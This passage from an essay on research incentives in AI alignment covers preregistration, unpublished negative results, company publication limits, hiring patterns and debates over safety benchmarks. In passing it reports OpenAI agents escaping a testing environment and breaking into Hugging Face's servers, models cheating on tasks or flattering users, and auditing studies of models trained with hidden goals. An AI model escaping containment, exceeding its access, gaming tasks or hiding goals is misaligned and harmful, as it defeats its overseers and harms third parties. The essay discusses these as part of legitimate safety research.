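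A published paper can also leave out failed attempts. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that every extra version of an experiment on people takes money and time. Testing another version on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher can change the prompt's wording, the model, the randomness of its answers or the rule for excluding odd replies, and then report only the version that worked. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their test questions and scoring are fixed, so researchers have fewer things to vary.

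To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in some the models' estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all of them anchor as people do, and appear to have checked the result carefully. A researcher who hurried to publish first and stopped at the first version that worked would produce the same kind of report without cheating.

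In an example closer to alignment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools. It found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, a practice they call "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that conferences don't ask for preregistration.

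### A proposal to register safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher sketched a remedy in which researchers would file a plan before running an experiment, and a linked journal would promise to publish the result however it turned out. This is close to a Registered Report, but it adds a public database that would show newcomers what others had already tried.

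Scher lists more drawbacks to the database than benefits. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed attempt unless they trust the person who made it, so someone competent would have to review the entries, and such people may have more valuable work to do. Tiokhin's simulations of rewards for negative results raised a similar problem. Companies would leave out private work. A researcher who had promised to publish could also be bound to release a result that turned out to be dangerous. If the database left out dangerous topics, a novice might find them by looking for the gaps, although Scher suspects this argument would count against any clear map of the field.

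Scher is also unsure how a database would affect which problems people choose. They might crowd onto whatever others had registered, or they might spread out because they would no longer all try the same bad idea first. Judging by the models of crowding, the second effect could be valuable. But rivals could also get ideas from registered plans, and Scher doesn't discuss whether fear of being scooped would keep people from registering. A database could avoid this by dating each plan but hiding it until publication, as the Protein Data Bank does with structures, but then researchers couldn't see what others were working on.

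Scher decided that the full scheme "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its cost and the cooperation it would need. He preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up failures, or well-known researchers saying in public that these write-ups are worth doing.

Vaccaro's version is less demanding, with no database of failures and no guarantee of publication. Before the main experiment, researchers would record the exact model, the full text of the prompts and the rules for discarding answers. They would also report how many prompts and models they had already tried. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is often good practice, but a reader who knows about the other fourteen will be more cautious about the result.

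Scher also wanted a record of failures because automated researchers could read thousands of minor negative results that no person has time for. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) similarly complains that AI systems that search the literature, propose experiments and write papers have little from which to learn what doesn't work if the literature leaves out failures. AI may also make failures quicker to write up, which would make lack of time a weaker excuse for not publishing them.

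### Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

Some alignment researchers do publish failures, even failures of methods they have spent years on. A language model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set, hoping that each feature will match a concept people recognise. In 2024 and early 2025, a good part of interpretability research went into improving these autoencoders.

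Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had put a lot of effort into the method and wanted to know whether it was useful. They tried using it to detect users who ask a model for something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). Then they tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. If the features matched concepts, a detector built from a few of them should still have worked well on the new requests.

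For comparison, the team used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes little compute and works directly on the model's activations. It was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to discard relevant information, because a probe did worse on its reconstruction of the activations than on the originals.

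The features did help in one way, by showing the team that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which they note may have helped the linear probes. Based on their results and failures reported by other groups, they gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They guessed that the field had put too much effort into it, but didn't think everyone should stop.

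The report appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in 2025 as part of Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*. Smith and colleagues say they didn't consider the material a good fit for a paper but thought others might benefit from it. In an earlier update, the Google DeepMind team had also shared replications and negative results that fell below its bar for a paper. In these cases, at least, researchers informally published work that they would probably never have submitted to a journal or conference.

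A LessWrong moderator chose the report for the site's curated list, partly because it reported negative results. In the comments, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, was grateful for the experiments but thought they tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the failure was better evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of a problem with autoencoders. A member of the team replied that their decision also rested on several other failed attempts to use the method, and that its few successes looked contrived.

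Another commenter recalled comparing linear probes with other methods at MATS in 2023 and finding faults in the probes that still seemed relevant. A register would have recorded these results, which appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. The commenter now thought that a separate paper might have helped.

Formal venues also accept negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at ICML, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no real advantage over simpler methods in the probing tasks they tried. Two members of the team also worked on the DeepMind report. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says it "really wanted SAEs to win" but repeatedly got promising results that vanished once it had built a strong simple method for comparison. A team in more of a hurry could have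 published the promising results without that comparison, and readers would have had no way of knowing that they didn't hold up.

The priority rule seems to have had little effect when several groups reported failures of sparse autoencoders at around the same time, on different tasks. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result was a strong reason to give up on the method, and they used the other groups' findings to support their argument. When each failure is weak evidence alone, a second report is nearly as useful as the first, so researchers have less reason to fear being second.

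Sparse autoencoders were fashionable, so their failure was news. A well-known team can also safely report that something didn't work. An unknown researcher who finds that an obscure method doesn't work has neither advantage, and outsiders can't see such cases.

### What AI companies let their researchers release

Researchers at AI companies may be unable to publish a result even when they want to. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who closely reviewed papers and blog posts and commented mostly on how the work would look. He said this affects which projects people start, since nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't clear. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

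*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay by a MATS participant, collects more testimony, some of it from private conversations. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less sure why, and thinks harmless reasons probably explain most of the withholding.

Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was writing mainly about practical work on problems such as hate speech and attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions, and said that theoretical risks weren't the company's focus. Gao also warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, one such colleague, met resistance on several projects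 when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had to convince several staff members first. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Nothing in the essay's summary of the article suggests that the embargo was aimed at safety research in particular. The sparse autoencoder report had come out only weeks before the article.

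An embargo like this could strengthen the effect of the priority rule, because a researcher who has to hold a finished paper for six months can lose the credit to someone who finished later. Structural biologists who were beaten to publication by months lost far more citations than those beaten by weeks. Someone who expects such a delay has a reason to choose projects that outsiders can't attempt, such as those that require an unreleased model.

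Two Anthropic employees described a looser system. In late 2023, a prominent member of staff told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that people are "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the work of writing it up. Neither named a paper that the company had held back.

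Secrecy also misleads outside researchers, who may avoid an obvious idea because they assume a company is already working on it. If no company is, nobody studies the idea. Models in which competitors hide their dead ends and have to interpret each other's silence predict something similar.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 raised the question of how freely company researchers may talk to outsiders. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

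By 1 October OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that this had destroyed the trust its work depends on (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

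According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes all three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

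Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared. In the accounts ABC News reports, neither side mentions a blocked paper or a dispute over credit, so the case is weak evidence about publication. It could still affect which results leave the company. The three fear that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, some of those colleagues may also be slower to share a worrying result with an outside evaluator, even where the rules allow it.

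### Danger, profit, image and time

Researchers leave results unpublished for different reasons, which outsiders can't tell apart. Some of these reasons have more to do with credit than others, so changing who gets credit would help in only some cases.

Some results are dangerous to publish. The clearest example is a working jailbreak for a model that millions of people use. Research on how models think might also help a competitor build a more capable model, and some researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from papers describing how models misbehave. Researchers who withhold a result for these reasons give up their claim to being first, so the desire for credit encourages them to publish. Giving more credit for being first would make this problem worse.

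Commercial advantage is harder to defend as a reason for withholding results. Customers want reliable models, so a company that finds a way to stop its models from cheating on tasks may prefer to keep it secret. It might also hide a safety method that it considers too expensive, to avoid being asked why it doesn't use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives an example from the self-driving car industry, where employees told interviewers that companies guard crash data because whoever solves a safety problem first gets to market first. Unlike getting credit for a discovery, getting to market first doesn't require publishing. The prospect of credit again gives the researchers themselves a reason to publish.

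A company's concern for its image most affects one kind of negative result, the finding that its own model does something bad. The failure of a research tool is much less embarrassing, which may be why DeepMind's report came out without any visible trouble. Credit plays no part when a communications team blocks a paper, but it does when a researcher expects that the work will never earn recognition and picks something safer. A company can therefore influence which problems researchers choose without rejecting a single paper, much as journals did with the researchers who ran the TESS experiments.

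Lack of time is probably the most common reason that results go unpublished, and the least sinister, since nobody has forbidden publication. It is also the reason most influenced by credit, because researchers who say they have no time usually mean that something else seemed more worth doing. A team at Anthropic may decide that a write-up of a failed method would not be useful enough to justify the effort, because few people would cite it and the team has another project to start. Some of these teams would find time to write up their failures if a clear account of a failure counted for as much as a modest success when its author next applied for a job.

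## What alignment researchers publish and what employers reward

Several people have counted what alignment researchers publish, though nobody can count the projects that came to nothing. Much of the published work consists of experiments on existing AI models, and far less of it tries to work out what alignment would require. Employers also mostly want people who run experiments. Competition to be first might have produced this pattern, but employers' hiring could have produced it on its own, and employers who describe what they look for don't mention who was first.

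### A year of papers and posts

The broadest count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts papers and posts into about 70 research agendas, meaning groups of work with similar methods or aims. The team gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and all the posts on the Alignment Forum and in LessWrong's AI category. A language model first sorted more than 3,000 links, but it made systematic omissions, so people then went through the links by hand. The finished review has about 800 links, up from about 300 a year earlier, partly because the field grew and partly because the team searched more thoroughly.

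The largest agenda, with 57 entries, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack existing models to find their faults. Sparse coding, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, has 44, and evaluating what models can do has 34. Agent foundations, the search for precise definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation, has 10. The learning-theoretic agenda has 6. Its researchers want a mathematical theory of agents that would specify what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person.

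These figures compare some of the biggest agendas with some of the smallest. Adding up everything in the review's section on evaluations, which includes red-teaming, gives 183 entries, and the nine agendas in its theory section have 65. That is nearly three to one, which is still lopsided, but much less so than 57 to 6. (Some works appear under more than one agenda, so neither total is a count of separate works.)

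The agendas also don't divide neatly into measurable and conceptual work. The entries on capability evaluations include an essay on why the risk of misalignment grows as AI becomes more capable, and some work on agent foundations consists of theorems, which other people can check. The entries on sparse coding include Kantamneni and colleagues' negative findings about sparse autoencoders. So a fashionable agenda can contain a good number of negative results, and we can't tell from its size how many.

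More seriously, Arb Research says it tried to include early-stage work that is hard to write up, but mostly failed. It captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about. It also left out private documents, where unfinished ideas often circulate. If Ines had spent the year on her account of deference, she would probably have had no entry, whereas her benchmark would have given her one within months. A field that split its time evenly between the two kinds of work would therefore still look skewed towards legible work in this count.

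The review's entries vary a lot in what they represent. Under capability evaluations, it lists one survey of evaluation methods twice, along with a funder's call for grant applications. One of the six entries for the learning-theoretic agenda is a LessWrong category page, which collects many posts. After the review came out, a commenter from AE Studio found that all three of the group's outputs were listed under invented titles, and that a listed critique of the group's approach didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected a language model was responsible and couldn't tell how many other sections had the same problem. The three links led to real work, so the count of outputs was about right, at least in that section.

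Arb Research has considered replacing the annual edition with one updated in real time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) already provides a newer count of conference papers. It examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that it almost never does. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, and 94 percent of them relied on automated metrics.

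That last figure shows that these conferences rarely accept safety research that doesn't rely on a metric, but not that safety researchers prefer metrics more than other machine learning researchers do. A paper that clarifies a concept and then runs a quick test of it might also count as relying on a metric. Silva also counted only main-track papers, which leaves out the position papers and benchmarks that NeurIPS puts in separate tracks.

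### More people, more papers

For most agendas, Arb Research also estimated how many people work on them full-time. Dividing the entries by these estimates gives a different picture.

| Agenda | Entries | Estimated full-time staff | Entries per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100 or more | 0.57 at most |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 0.44–0.88 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100 or more | 0.34 at most |
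| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 10 | 1–10 | 1 at least |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Theorists have more entries per person than experimenters do. This doesn't mean they are more productive, because a blog post counts as much as a paper that took twenty people and a lot of computing power. The reviewers may also have listed nearly everything from an agenda with three researchers and only a sample from one with many.

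The staff numbers are also rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on a single group of agendas, which covers the ordinary work of AI companies' training teams. The estimated size of the field depends heavily on whether those people count as safety researchers.

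Even so, red-teaming has over thirty times as many people as the learning-theoretic agenda but fewer than ten times as many entries. There is no sign here that theorists are withholding results. There are few theory papers mainly because there are few theorists, so a better explanation would look at how people come to work on one agenda instead of another. That depends in good part on who will hire or fund them.

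### Whom employers wanted in 2024

The mentoring programme MATS has twice interviewed employers and funders about the people they need. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues draw on 31 anonymous interviews to describe three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an established agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors develop new ways of thinking about the problem and link theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough about research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

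AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run and questions to turn into experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. A Connector had usually founded the organisation to pursue one idea and had little use for another Connector with a different idea. Organisations with ten to thirty staff most wanted Amplifiers. Universities mainly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies did. One interviewee, when asked whether their organisation could use another big-ideas person, said that many of the people available "don't actually have very good ideas".

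Funders of independent researchers similarly saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. So a researcher who avoids a crowded topic for fear of being scooped may be unable to get funding for a less crowded one.

Connectors differ somewhat from conceptual researchers, since most connectors can also design and run experiments. Prospects were worse for people who wanted to do theory with little connection to current AI systems. For them, yams and colleagues saw few opportunities in the job and funding market.

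But many people who wanted to be Connectors applied to MATS, apparently far more than employers wanted to hire. yams and colleagues also noticed that researchers seemed to consider it "high-status" to have a complete account of how advanced AI could go wrong, although such accounts are very hard to get right. So in 2024 conceptual ambition earned some credit from peers, but employers mostly weren't looking for it. This doesn't fit well with the suspicion that newcomers choose measurable problems because they want recognition. Many of them seem to have wanted recognition for big ideas, and then found that the jobs were for people who run experiments.

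MATS responded by planning to admit more Iterators, because they are easier to identify, train and place. An inexperienced Iterator can contribute to somebody else's project fairly soon, whereas a Connector may need a long time and many conversations to produce anything useful. The programme's research phase lasted only ten weeks. Selecting applicants this way can move a field towards experiments even if no applicant changes their mind about what is worth studying, much as safe laboratories took over in some of O'Connor's simulations.

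Good Iterators are also easier to identify than good Connectors. yams and colleagues say that if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and one has substantially more papers of the same quality, that one is the better Iterator. The same goes for the faster of two people who get the same score on a coding test. Recognising a good Connector usually takes several experts and weeks of conversation, so employers find Connectors hard to judge, just as readers find conceptual results hard to judge.

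These two tests of an Iterator both reward speed. Someone who spends two years on one careful paper will look worse than someone who writes four decent ones in that time, even if neither is racing anyone to publish first.

The interviews are better evidence of what employers say they want than of whom they hire. yams and colleagues present a "distilled consensus" and don't report how many interviewees held each view. They also chose whom to interview, and organisations that MATS didn't ask might have wanted something else.

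### A mentor's word and a public record

In late 2025 MATS did another 23 interviews, including some about policy jobs this time. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But they were most persuaded to hire someone by having worked with that person directly or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, which they considered much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references didn't help much because, as one interviewee complained, every professor says their students are brilliant.

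Employers rely heavily on references because they have few senior people to supervise beginners, and a bad hire wastes those people's time. MATS suggests that mentors could help by filling in a standard evaluation of each newcomer's research taste, speed, communication and independence. It doesn't list being first to publish among the qualities to evaluate.

Being scooped should hurt a job applicant with a good mentor less than it would in a field that hires from lists of publications, because the mentor saw the work happen and can vouch for it even if another team posted first. Publications matter even less for some jobs. When AI companies need people to put safety methods into their products, they often choose their own engineers, who already know the company's code.

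A public record of their work probably matters more to people who don't have a mentor yet. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports a survey that he and Benjamin Todd conducted for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The 38 respondents, who ran organisations working on advanced AI, strongly encouraged applicants to work in public, through projects, blog posts and even comments. Barnes explains that employers need to know that someone can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable".

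An applicant could show all of that by carefully repeating somebody else's experiment, or by explaining why a method failed. The advice gives no special reason to race to be first, although a new result might still impress an employer more. The advice also covers policy and operations jobs. Respondents found good chiefs of staff and Mandarin speakers among the hardest people to hire, so the survey isn't mainly about researchers.

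In 2024 MATS also surveyed former participants from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, about what they had published. Seventy-two people replied, or 46 percent, and 68 percent of them had published alignment research during or since the programme. The true figure for all participants could range from about 31 percent, if nobody who ignored the survey had published, to about 85 percent, if all of them had. It is probably somewhat below 68 percent, because people who had published were presumably keener to reply.

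LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45 percent. These posts don't have to pass review, so conference reviewers' preference for scores is less likely to have determined what these newcomers worked on. But a post can still lead to a job if an employer reads it and likes it, which gives its author a reason to write what employers want.

Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. When asked how the programme had helped, 49 percent of people in that part of the survey said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent said it had given them "legible career capital", which presumably means achievements an employer can easily recognise. One person said those skills and a workshop paper had led directly to a job in alignment.

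Another had about ten ideas for projects and planned to start with "the quicker, tractable ones", especially those that connected with other people's work, because they thought a write-up might otherwise get a few upvotes on LessWrong and be forgotten. This person seems to have worried about being ignored. Unlike a fear of being scooped, that worry would push a researcher towards busy topics. This is only one comment, which MATS picked from a selection of replies. The published results include no questions about being scooped, so we can't say which worry is more common.

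Employers' preferences may already be changing. Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the everyday work of running experiments. They expected to need fewer junior people to carry out other people's plans. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the new report's author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly looked for ones with extremely good research taste or some of a Connector's skills. If the forecast is right, AI will soon do the kind of work that newcomers practise when they build one benchmark after another to suit today's employers.

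### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Employers' needs explain the lopsided counts quite well, without assuming that credit for being first played a role. Employers wanted people to run experiments, funders wanted proposals on established agendas, MATS selected people accordingly, and those people published experiments.

Credit for being first could still matter to employers, since a company or non-profit might want fast experimenters to help it be the first to report something about each new model. The interviewees gave a simpler reason, the backlog of experiments. They may also sincerely believe that experiments on real systems teach us more than theory does, as many researchers who run experiments surely do. Alignment researchers disagree about this, but someone who believes it would choose experiments even if their career didn't depend on it.

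Following the same researchers before and after they get secure funding, such as a permanent post or a five-year grant, could show why they chose measurable problems. Those who did so only to get the next grant should shift towards slower conceptual work, while those who thought experiments were more useful should carry on as before. A striking new AI model might also change what everybody works on in the meantime, so a funder could compare the grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed the same grant.

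The comparison would have some weaknesses. A researcher with a permanent post may still choose projects that will get her students hired, and after ten years of running experiments she may be good at little else. If she did switch to conceptual work, we would know that insecurity had been holding her back, but not which pressure had mattered, because secure funding frees her from impatient funders, from hiring panels that skim tables of scores, and from the need to be first.

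Isolating the effect of the fear of being scooped would require the number of rivals to change while a researcher's job and funding stayed the same. Suppose a large laboratory announces that it is building a benchmark for hidden mistakes, and some researchers working on similar benchmarks hear about it months before others do. If those who hear first work less carefully or post their work sooner, the fear of being scooped is affecting their timing, as it did for Ines. If they abandon the topic, their next project would show whether competition sends people towards conceptual questions, as the simple models predict, or just on to another benchmark.

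The shift that employers expect could be informative too. If they start hiring many Connectors and researchers move into conceptual work, while the first team to publish still gets as much of the credit as before, that would be good evidence that jobs had been steering people all along. The evidence would need to come from counting people rather than papers, because AI also makes experiments cheaper, so the number of red-teaming papers could double even if half the red-teamers left for other agendas.

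MATS and the larger funders can best make such comparisons, since they know who applied, who got in and what each person proposed to do. But they might struggle to find enough cases. The learning-theoretic agenda had about three full-time people in 2025. If two experimenters with new permanent posts joined, it would grow by two thirds, but two people are far too few to show why anyone moved.

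## The dispute among alignment researchers over measurable problems

Alignment researchers disagree about whether too much of their field consists of experiments. Critics think people choose problems on which progress is visible and neglect the ones that will decide whether advanced AI is safe. Defenders think a lack of good measures of progress holds alignment back. Studies of safety benchmarks partly support the critics, because many of the scores mostly reflect a model's general capabilities, but the studies don't show that conceptual work would have done better. Hardly anyone on either side asks how credit for being first affects which problems researchers choose.

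### Under the streetlight

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most alignment researchers tackle problems because they are easy, when humanity's survival probably depends on harder ones. Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on alignment theory, compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

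His main explanation is a story about two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He produces some toy results and continues, and funders keep funding him because they can easily see that he has made progress on something, though they find it very hard to tell whether it matters. What Alice learned might have helped the next person, but like many negative results it earns her nothing. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, without anyone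 having planned it.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He also imagines Carol, who notices the hardest part of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this by saying that the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can solve the harder problem for us. Wentworth also blames recruitment, because he thinks student clubs bring in ordinary science undergraduates, while progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc.

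Wentworth mostly assumes that researchers are looking in the wrong place. He says that answering everyone's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he links to arguments elsewhere. His account of Carol is nearly impossible to test, because he treats whatever reason she gives as a rationalisation. The story of Alice and Bob is easier to check. A training programme could find out whether people who began on theoretical problems left alignment sooner than people who began on experiments. Such a result wouldn't show that the theoretical problems mattered more, because, as Wentworth admits, the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones.

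Some researchers explain the popularity of interpretability in much the same way. They say it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas many directions that might do more to make very advanced AI safe are miserable to work on because it's hard to tell whether you are making progress. Others point out that interpretability teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs, and that companies know how to judge it. Fashion may matter too. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

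Quick feedback can also drive people away from a popular topic. Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than a much simpler method. A team trying to define deference might take years to discover a comparable mistake.

### Ideas that look useless at first

Benchmarks may also do harm by leading researchers to abandon ideas before anyone can see their uses. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some of the bones in the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw. Ideas can be reused in this way only if someone preserves them in the meantime. The LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997, attracted little attention for years while the field favoured methods that did better on the benchmarks of the day,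 but it later powered voice assistants.

Lotfi and colleagues think this matters more for alignment than for ordinary AI research. People have to work out together what counts as safe or aligned, and they still disagree about it, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. Decades of experience suggested that higher scores on capability benchmarks meant real progress, but nobody has established this for alignment. If researchers rely on scores too early, they may improve whatever they happened to measure first and never find out what they should have measured.

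The obvious difficulty is that nobody can count the ideas that were abandoned. All the neglected ideas in the paper's examples eventually succeeded, and benchmarks sometimes helped. Neural networks, for example, were long out of favour, but their excellent results on an image-recognition benchmark in 2012 convinced much of the field. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't identify what was lost, and compare their case to protecting species without knowing which ones will prove essential. They also cite evidence that topics in AI research have stopped becoming more varied, but accept that the cost of computing power and industry influence contribute to this.

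They don't want to abolish benchmarks. They say that if they are wrong, following their advice would make research somewhat less efficient. That may be too optimistic if human-level AI is close, because researchers who spent the next few years on ideas with no visible results would not be doing other safety work.

### Why a paper might help

People who defend conventional publication worry instead that researchers who never have to produce anything concrete will fool themselves. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an older forum post, warns that alignment risks "building castles in the air". It calls for more peer-reviewed papers because writing one forces a researcher to offer a concrete solution to a concrete problem, and reviewers then give feedback. Clearer problems might also attract excellent researchers who care about AI safety but don't know where to start.

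One commenter described the proposal as creating the ImageNet of alignment, after the image-recognition contest that neural networks won in 2012. Others doubted that anyone could do this. They argued that alignment lacks agreed problems because researchers are still looking for the right ones, and that simplifying the problem without losing what makes it hard might be most of the work. A commenter also objected that academics have to publish, so they study current systems and choose parts of the problem they can solve quickly. The author accepted that some people would chase the measure instead of the goal, but thought this would still be an improvement on a field "unable to measure much progress".

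In *Publish or perish*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a participant worried that some researchers believe they are making real progress when a reviewer would quickly show that the work had already been done or wasn't well thought through. A novelty rule does some good here, since researchers have to read others' work to check whether they are first. Another participant agreed that researchers may put too little effort into communicating with outsiders, but doubted that getting papers into machine learning conferences was usually the solution.

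Peer review would probably catch an argument with a missing step. It is less likely to help Wentworth's Bob, because a reviewer can approve his toy results as new, correct and clearly written without asking whether solving the problem would make advanced AI any safer.

### A score for finding hidden goals

Sam Marks, the interpretability researcher who had objected to DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, makes the most detailed case for measurement in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He observes that designers of AI architectures can say exactly what counts as success because they have an agreed number to improve, while alignment researchers usually can't. As a result, he says, newcomers to alignment don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and the field defers to a few prominent people who disagree with one another.

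He proposes a number for one part of alignment, auditing, which means investigating an AI system for bad behaviour or hidden goals. It works as follows:

1. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, so that they know the right answer.
2. They ask an AI agent to investigate the model and find out what is wrong with it, and repeat this many times.
3. They give the agent a new tool and see whether it succeeds more often.

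When Marks's colleagues at Anthropic tried this, interpretability tools and a training-data search tool seemed to help most. On this view, an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of test models.

Marks acknowledges that this is far off. For open-ended audits there was only one good test model, and it had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. The team had to use it both to improve its agents and to test them, which can make results look better than they are. A tool might also work only on artificial cases. Marks suggests adding commercial models with known faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

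Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, replied in the comments on Marks's post that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. Working out exactly which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would settle would have been about as hard as devising the theory. He thought bad metrics were worse than none, and wanted newcomers to feel unsure what to work on because the field is confusing.

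Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics, but replied that Ngo's argument applies to setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not progress on it is measured with a number, and that Ngo hadn't said what was wrong with this particular problem. He also thought that the best way to show an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb. This is a fair reply for auditing, but it doesn't help a researcher whose insight has no application yet. Marks accepted that people may not know which problem an insight will solve until they have had the insight.

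Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, worried that a tool that scores well now could fail on the systems that concern him most. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so simply talking to them and watching what they do often exposes those aims. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems he is concerned about. Building a better test model requires a detailed idea of how a dangerous AI system might come about and behave. Developing that idea is largely conceptual work, so Marks's number would depend on the kind of research that Ngo fears it would crowd out.

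### What safety benchmarks turned out to measure

Alignment researchers had already been using scores for years, so we can check how well those scores worked. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the main pattern in its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as the capability scores did. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

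| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
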